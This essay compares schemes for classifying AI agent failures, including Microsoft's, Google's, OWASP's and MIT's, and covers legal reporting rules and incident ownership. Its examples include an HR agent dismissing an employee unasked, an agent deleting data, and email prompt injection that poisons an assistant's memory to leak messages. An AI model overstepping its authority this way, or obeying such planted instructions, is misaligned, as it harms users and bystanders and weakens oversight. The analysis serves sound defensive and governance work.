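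Responsibility for approval screens needs to be shared too. The 2025 edition lists uninformed consent as a safety failure, but the 2026 update advises companies to audit approval screens "as a security control". The update gives separate advice to builders, red teams, security engineers, and people who operate or defend agents, but none specifically to responsible AI staff. A security audit would probably check whether an attacker can wear users down with repeated requests. It might not check whether an ordinary user understands a single legitimate request, which is closer to the failure listed in 2025. Interface designers could be responsible for the wording and security staff for the audit, provided that the audit includes cases without an attacker.

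### What the label changes in law

Legal responsibility can depend on whether there was an attack. Qi and colleagues compare two cases under US law, where liability for AI is still unsettled. In the first, a company provides no guardrails, and it could be liable when its model fails and causes harm. In the second, the company follows best practice, but users get around the guardrails and use the model to cause harm. A court might then find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

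The company could also argue that the industry has not settled on a best practice for stopping such attacks, so nobody can show that the company fell short. Qi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who wrote in 2020 that it was unclear what reasonable care would mean for the operational security of AI. So a company accused of negligence may prefer to describe a failure as an attack.

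This defence looks weaker for the email assistant. In the case Qi and colleagues describe, users misuse the model themselves, but in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim, and the company sold her a product meant to read messages from strangers. US courts can also hold a company liable for harm caused by a third party if the company should have foreseen it. Microsoft's published experiment would make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody expected memory poisoning.

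Reporting laws depend less on the cause of a failure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if death or bodily injury results (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Loss of control of a model is a separate category, also limited to cases that cause death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can involve a model evading the control of its developer or user (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

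SB 53 distinguishes an intrusion from a model that escapes control, but the developer must report either within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). The distinction therefore affects which incidents qualify for reporting, but not who has to report them.

Most failures in Microsoft's taxonomy would fall outside these rules. The email assistant leaked messages without injuring anyone. Even if a leak led to an injury, the intrusion category probably wouldn't apply, because the attacker changed the assistant's memory, not the model's weights.

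The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its outcome, so an attack and an accident can both qualify. Latham & Watkins summarises the definition as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

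The words "incident" and "malfunction" don't correspond to security and safety either. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act defines neither clearly. The European Commission's draft reporting guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), infer from the wording that a malfunction isn't an incident. But they describe a malfunction by how the system performs, which leaves open whether someone caused it on purpose.

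The cause can still affect which authority receives the report. NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, a definition close to the property test. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft guidelines treat some high-risk systems as already covered by equivalent reporting rules, such as those in NIS 2. For these systems, the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. An operator of such a system might therefore report an outage under cybersecurity rules and a discriminatory decision under the AI Act.

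The draft guidelines cover only high-risk systems. When the Commission published the draft, it expected the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026. Freshfields notes that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An agent may be a high-risk system built on another company's general-purpose model, so one failure could lead to reports from two companies.

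### Separate owners or one owner

The main reason to give safety and security failures separate owners is that they require different expertise. Qi and colleagues observe that security work requires people who can think like an attacker and build defences against attackers who adapt. Safety work deals more directly with harm to society, and often requires knowledge of how people and institutions use a system. In aviation, one set of specialists handles aircraft standards and procedures, and another handles passenger screening and cockpit doors.

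Making one party responsible for both safety and security can also lead it to neglect one of them. US medical device makers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. In AI, Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on one of Meta's language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, but with the medical example they suggest that a party responsible for safety may neglect attackers unless it has an explicit duty to consider them.

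The main reason to have one owner for both safety and security failures is that people have to act before they know the cause. Suppose an assistant at an engineering firm emails a price list to a competitor. An employee approved the email, but the approval request didn't name the recipient or mention the attachment. The assistant took the address from its memory, where it had saved the competitor as a project contact. The log doesn't show where that entry came from. A stranger may have planted it, or the assistant may have misread an old email.

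Under the property test, this is a security failure because the firm lost control of confidential data. The attacker test is inconclusive so far. In Microsoft's taxonomy, the vague request belongs under safety, and the false contact under security if someone planted it. The table shows the four duties under each arrangement.

| Duty | Separate owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing | Specialists protect the memory and test approval requests, but may never test the two together | One team tests the whole process, but may lack a specialist |
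| Receiving reports | The employee has to guess which team to tell | The employee has one address to write to |
| Fixing | Each team makes the repair it knows best, perhaps only after the other has finished | Both repairs can start at once, but a hasty one may destroy evidence |
| Answering | Each team can blame the other's part of the system | One person explains what happened, relying on specialists for the facts |

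Suppose employees receive 20 vague approval requests a day. Security staff need ten days to decide whether there was an attack, and designers need three days to rewrite the request. If the designers wait for the security team to hand over the case, the new request will be ready after 13 days, and employees will have approved or rejected 260 vague ones. If both teams start immediately, the number falls to 60. Teams that each own one kind of failure could also start immediately, but only if they had agreed beforehand what to do when the cause is unknown.

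A single owner without security experience could make a different mistake by deleting the false contact, the quickest repair, before anyone copies the memory. The firm would then find it harder to trace the contact or learn whether the same message had reached other assistants. If there was an attacker, better approval requests alone wouldn't stop the next attempt against an employee who approves everything.

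Attacks and accidents also call for different degrees of secrecy. OpenAI asks researchers not to publicise a vulnerability while it works on a fix, because the details could help other attackers. After an accident, the firm has more reason to warn all its staff immediately. In the ambiguous case, it could tell them to check recipients without explaining how the false contact entered the memory.

The better arrangement depends on the duty. Specialists help most with prevention, but reports should all go to one place. Google's shared panel pays the highest reward available under either its security or its abuse rules, so researchers don't have to choose the right label. For each incident, one person should coordinate the repairs and make sure that someone answers for the failure. It makes sense to choose that person from the team that runs the product, since the product is known before the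 cause is.

The coordinator needs the authority to make both teams act and, in this case, to switch off the assistant's email access during the investigation. If a supplier runs the assistant, the firm's contract should also guarantee access to the logs. Otherwise, the coordinator would have to ask the supplier for evidence that might show the supplier was at fault.

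## Other ways to classify agent failures

Microsoft's taxonomy is one of many. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They say that the same word may describe different problems, and different words may describe the same one. The first version of the repository, from August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks.

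How a failure is classified depends heavily on the scheme. Microsoft's whitepaper puts the email leak caused by a planted instruction under security, along with the case of the HR agent that dismissed an employee without being asked to. It puts the calendar that unfairly favours staff in the United States under safety, although of the three failures only the email leak involves an attacker.

### What the other schemes sort by

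Google sorts agent risks by outcome. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes two major risks: rogue actions, which are unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, and sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent improperly reveals private information. Both count as security risks, but a rogue action doesn't need an attacker. In one example, a user tells an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, lists the same two risks and states that a rogue action can happen accidentally or maliciously.

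Sorting failures by outcome makes sense because some controls apply regardless of the cause. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. These limits would apply whether a hidden instruction or a misunderstanding led to the purchase.

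But fixed rules don't work well for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For example, an agent may read a document and send an email because the user wants a summary or because an attacker wants the contents. Google therefore adds defences that use AI models, including classifiers that look for instructions hidden in data. Those classifiers wouldn't catch an agent that picks the wrong Mike, because that mistake involves no hidden instructions, so a developer choosing defences still has to think about what causes a failure. Google's questionnaire doesn't help much with accidents, because its question about testing covers only prompt injection. A company could answer yes without ever having tested an ambiguous request.

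OWASP wrote its list for people who build and defend agents. OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with 2026 in the title, as a guide to the most critical security risks. OWASP's *Resources Library* shows no later edition, although OWASP has since issued a new list for language model applications. Two members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, served on the review board, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The ten risks are:

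1. agent goal hijack;
2. tool misuse and exploitation;
3. identity and privilege abuse;
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities;
5. unexpected code execution;
6. memory and context poisoning;
7. insecure inter-agent communication;
8. cascading failures;
9. human-agent trust exploitation;
10. rogue agents.

Several of the risks on OWASP's agentic list don't require an attacker, even though OWASP presents them all as security risks. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the review board, quotes the definitions. Tool misuse covers an agent that stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way", and a cascading failure can start with a hallucination.

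Human-agent trust exploitation can come from "adversaries or misaligned designs", so it could cover both an attacker who wears down the person approving an agent's actions and an approval request that is too vague. Microsoft puts these two failures in different columns. However, the definition ends with "for malicious purposes", which does not fit a request that is vague because of poor design. The entry also concerns people who trust an agent too much, whereas Microsoft's trust erosion concerns people who come to trust one less.

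The entry on rogue agents is the hardest to define. The definition that Resilient Cyber quotes covers "malicious or compromised" agents, while Microsoft's summary also includes agents that drift. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives the Replit deletion as its example, although nobody had compromised that agent. It puts the Amazon Q attack under tool misuse, which also covers accidents, so the accident has a more sinister heading than the attack. The Amazon Q attack would fit at least as well under supply chain vulnerabilities, which include compromised update channels, because the planted code reached users in an official release.

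The MIT AI Risk Repository, the database that Slattery and colleagues built, uses two classifications together. Its Causal Taxonomy has three fields:

- entity, whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the risk;
- intent, whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or unspecified;
- timing, whether the risk occurs before deployment, after it or at an unspecified time.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's Domain Taxonomy classifies risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Together with the repository's three other classifications, which have three options each, this allows in principle 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 648 combinations, compared with four in Microsoft's table. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the repository's fourth version in December 2025.

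The repository doesn't fully separate causes from effects. Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as a classification by effect, but one of them is "Malicious Actors", which is a cause. The intent field also differs from the attacker test because it doesn't require malice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "intentional" as "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The manager's rule in the example of the Seattle and Bangalore offices fits none of Microsoft's entries well. But the repository can record it as human, intentional and after deployment, in the domain that covers discrimination.

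The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI. It separates misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, separates misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary. Distinguishing loss of control from accidents would be useful for an agent like Mythos 5 in AISI's test, since "malfunction" doesn't fit an agent that skilfully attacks strangers very well.

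### Where the three failures fall

The placements below are an interpretation, except for Microsoft's own.

| Scheme | Email leak | Dismissal | Unfair calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 edition | Security: memory poisoning | Security: excessive agency | Safety: harms of allocation |
| Google | Rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure | Rogue actions | No clear place |
| OWASP | Goal hijack; memory and context poisoning | Tool misuse; perhaps rogue agents | No place |
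| MIT, cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intent unclear, after deployment | AI, unintentional, timing unclear |
| MIT, domain | Privacy and security | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Discrimination and toxicity |
| International AI Safety Report | Misuse, on a broad reading | Malfunction | Malfunction |

The email leak fits at least one category in every scheme, and in some it fits two. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a malicious email that makes an agent leak its user's data. They classify this as a rogue action, but it is also a disclosure. In the MIT repository, the leak fits both the subdomain for compromised privacy and the one for attacks on AI systems. It counts as "misuse" only if that term includes making someone else's agent act against its user.

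Listing a failure under two risks is harmless in a guide for developers but distorts incident statistics. Suppose a company has 20 such leaks and five accidental deletions in a year. If staff file each leak under both of Google's risks, they will record 25 rogue actions and 20 disclosures, or 45 entries for 25 incidents.

The schemes differ on which broad category the dismissal belongs to. Microsoft, Google and OWASP would all call it a security matter, while the MIT repository would put it under system safety and the International AI Safety Report would count it as a malfunction. This difference probably has more to do with the schemes' intended readers than with the dismissal, since Google and OWASP were writing for people who secure agents.

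The MIT intent field is also hard to fill in for the dismissal. The agent dismissed the employee as a step towards dealing with poor performance, so it expected the outcome, but the manager had expected only advice. The definition of "intentional" doesn't specify whose expectation counts, so two people could code the same dismissal differently even if they agreed about what had happened.

The unfair calendar fits the fewest categories. OWASP's list leaves out unfairness, which is reasonable for a list of the ten most critical security risks, but a company that used only that list wouldn't look for it. Google's paper might cover the calendar as "harmful" behaviour. The questionnaire is narrower. It defines a rogue action as one that doesn't match the user's intent, so the calendar's action wouldn't count, because a Seattle manager asked for a meeting and got one at a convenient time.

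A policy engine would probably miss the unfairness too, because it checks one action at a time and the pattern appears only across many invitations. Google's approach is good at stopping single bad actions, such as the dismissal and the email leak.

None of the four alternatives makes loss of user trust a main category. The MIT repository mentions mistrust as a possible result of opaque systems, and Microsoft also treats it as an effect.

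### Recording separate fields

A company could also record the cause, the property lost, the party harmed and the effect separately, instead of choosing between two pillars. Incident researchers already do something similar. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Incident Tracker classifies reported incidents by risk domain, cause, type and severity of harm, and the people affected, among other things. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 499 public incidents by the harm, how it occurred and who experienced it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, offers several classifications, including MIT's.

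For the three failures, the fields might look like this. The name of the failure mode stays as a field of its own.

| Field | Email leak | Dismissal | Unfair calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Memory poisoning | Excessive agency | Harms of allocation |
| Cause | An attacker's email, which the assistant stored unchecked | Nobody limited what the agent could do | Model bias, and no rule for setting priorities |
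| Property lost | Integrity of the memory, then confidentiality | Integrity, arguably | None |
| Party harmed | The user and the company | The employee | Staff outside the United States |
| Effect | Private messages reach an outsider | A lost job and perhaps a lawsuit | Worse working hours for one group |

The dismissal now looks more like the unfair calendar than like the email leak, although Microsoft puts the dismissal and the leak in the same column. Neither the dismissal nor the calendar involves an attacker. In both, the designers left out a rule, and the person harmed may never have used the agent. Microsoft's two columns don't show these similarities.

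The fields also preserve the answers to all three tests. Readers can apply the attacker test using the cause, and the property and harm tests using the next two rows. A company can therefore work out a safety or security label from a full record, whichever definition its regulator or customer uses. If the record of the email leak contained only the word "security", nobody could tell whether an attacker had been involved, a property had been lost, or both.

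A field for the cause should have a separate value for a decision by someone entitled to make it, such as the manager who favoured Seattle. It should also distinguish "unknown so far" from "none of these", because an incident whose cause is unknown so far needs more investigation. In MIT's entity field, "other" covers both, since it means some other reason or an ambiguous one. That is reasonable for a database of risks taken from documents, where the coder can't ask what the writer meant.

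Fields are less useful before anything has gone wrong. A developer can learn from OWASP's and Microsoft's lists that an attacker could tamper with a tool's description, but not from a blank box marked "cause". The lists are better for design and the fields for keeping records, and a company can use both.

### The cost of a longer form

More fields mean more work. Suppose a company receives 400 reports a month, and a single label takes one minute while a full set of fields takes six. The full set would take 40 hours a month instead of just under seven. Staff could save most of the extra time by recording only the property lost and the party harmed at first, which might take two minutes, and completing the record for the most serious tenth of reports. That would take 16 hours:

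> (400 × 2 + 40 × 4) / 60 = 16

The drawback is that the minor reports would have no recorded cause. If an attacker was testing the agent with small, harmless attempts, those reports might contain the evidence.

Longer forms also give people more to disagree about. If two people agree on each of four fields 85% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will fill in all four identically only

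> 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

or 52% of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because most of their records will still match on three fields, and a reviewer can see which one is in dispute. When two people disagree about a single label, the reviewer may not know whether they read the evidence differently or just meant different things by "security".

Classifications can also disagree because a scheme's categories change. The AI Incident Database describes the MIT scheme as having 23 subdomains, but MIT now lists 24. A company that adds a value to one of its fields would likewise have to recode its old records or accept that the old and new figures don't quite match. Some organisations deal with this problem by translating between schemes. OWASP's library, for example, includes a crosswalk that connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established industry frameworks.

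A more serious objection is that the attacker test depends mostly on the cause of a failure, which is often unknown at first and sometimes can't be determined from the logs. Critics could fairly say that filling in a form but leaving the "cause" box empty is no better than guessing.

A first label can be provisional. If the form has separate fields, staff can record what they know, leave the cause open, and fill it in later without withdrawing the rest of the record. Even Anthropic took six weeks to revise its explanation of its models' intrusions. The form should therefore include a date for reviewing the cause and keep earlier entries, so that the company can check how often its first guesses were wrong.

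A provisional label still has to lead to a decision, because evidence disappears while people wait. Suppose that treating an accident as an attack wastes two days of work, and treating an attack as an accident costs 50 days. If *p* is the probability of an attack, it is cheaper to assume one when

> 50*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above about 4%. On those figures, the company should preserve the logs and look for an attacker after most unexplained leaks, even if nearly all of them turn out to be accidents. With the unfair calendar, an attack may be less likely and the cost of missing one lower, so checking the model's default first could be sensible.

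The remaining objection is that the four fields don't show which team should handle a report, as the label "security" does. A company can fix this with a rule, for example that security staff see every report with a lost security property or a suspected attacker, and responsible AI staff see every report in which someone outside the system was harmed. The email leak would then go to both teams, and the unfair calendar to responsible AI staff.

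This brings back the two pillars, but as a rule for sending reports rather than a description of the failure. The company can change the rule without relabelling old records and can send one report to two teams, though each incident would still need one coordinator. In the case of the dismissal, responsible AI staff would see the report because an employee lost a job, but whether security staff saw it would depend on how the person filling in the form understood "integrity".
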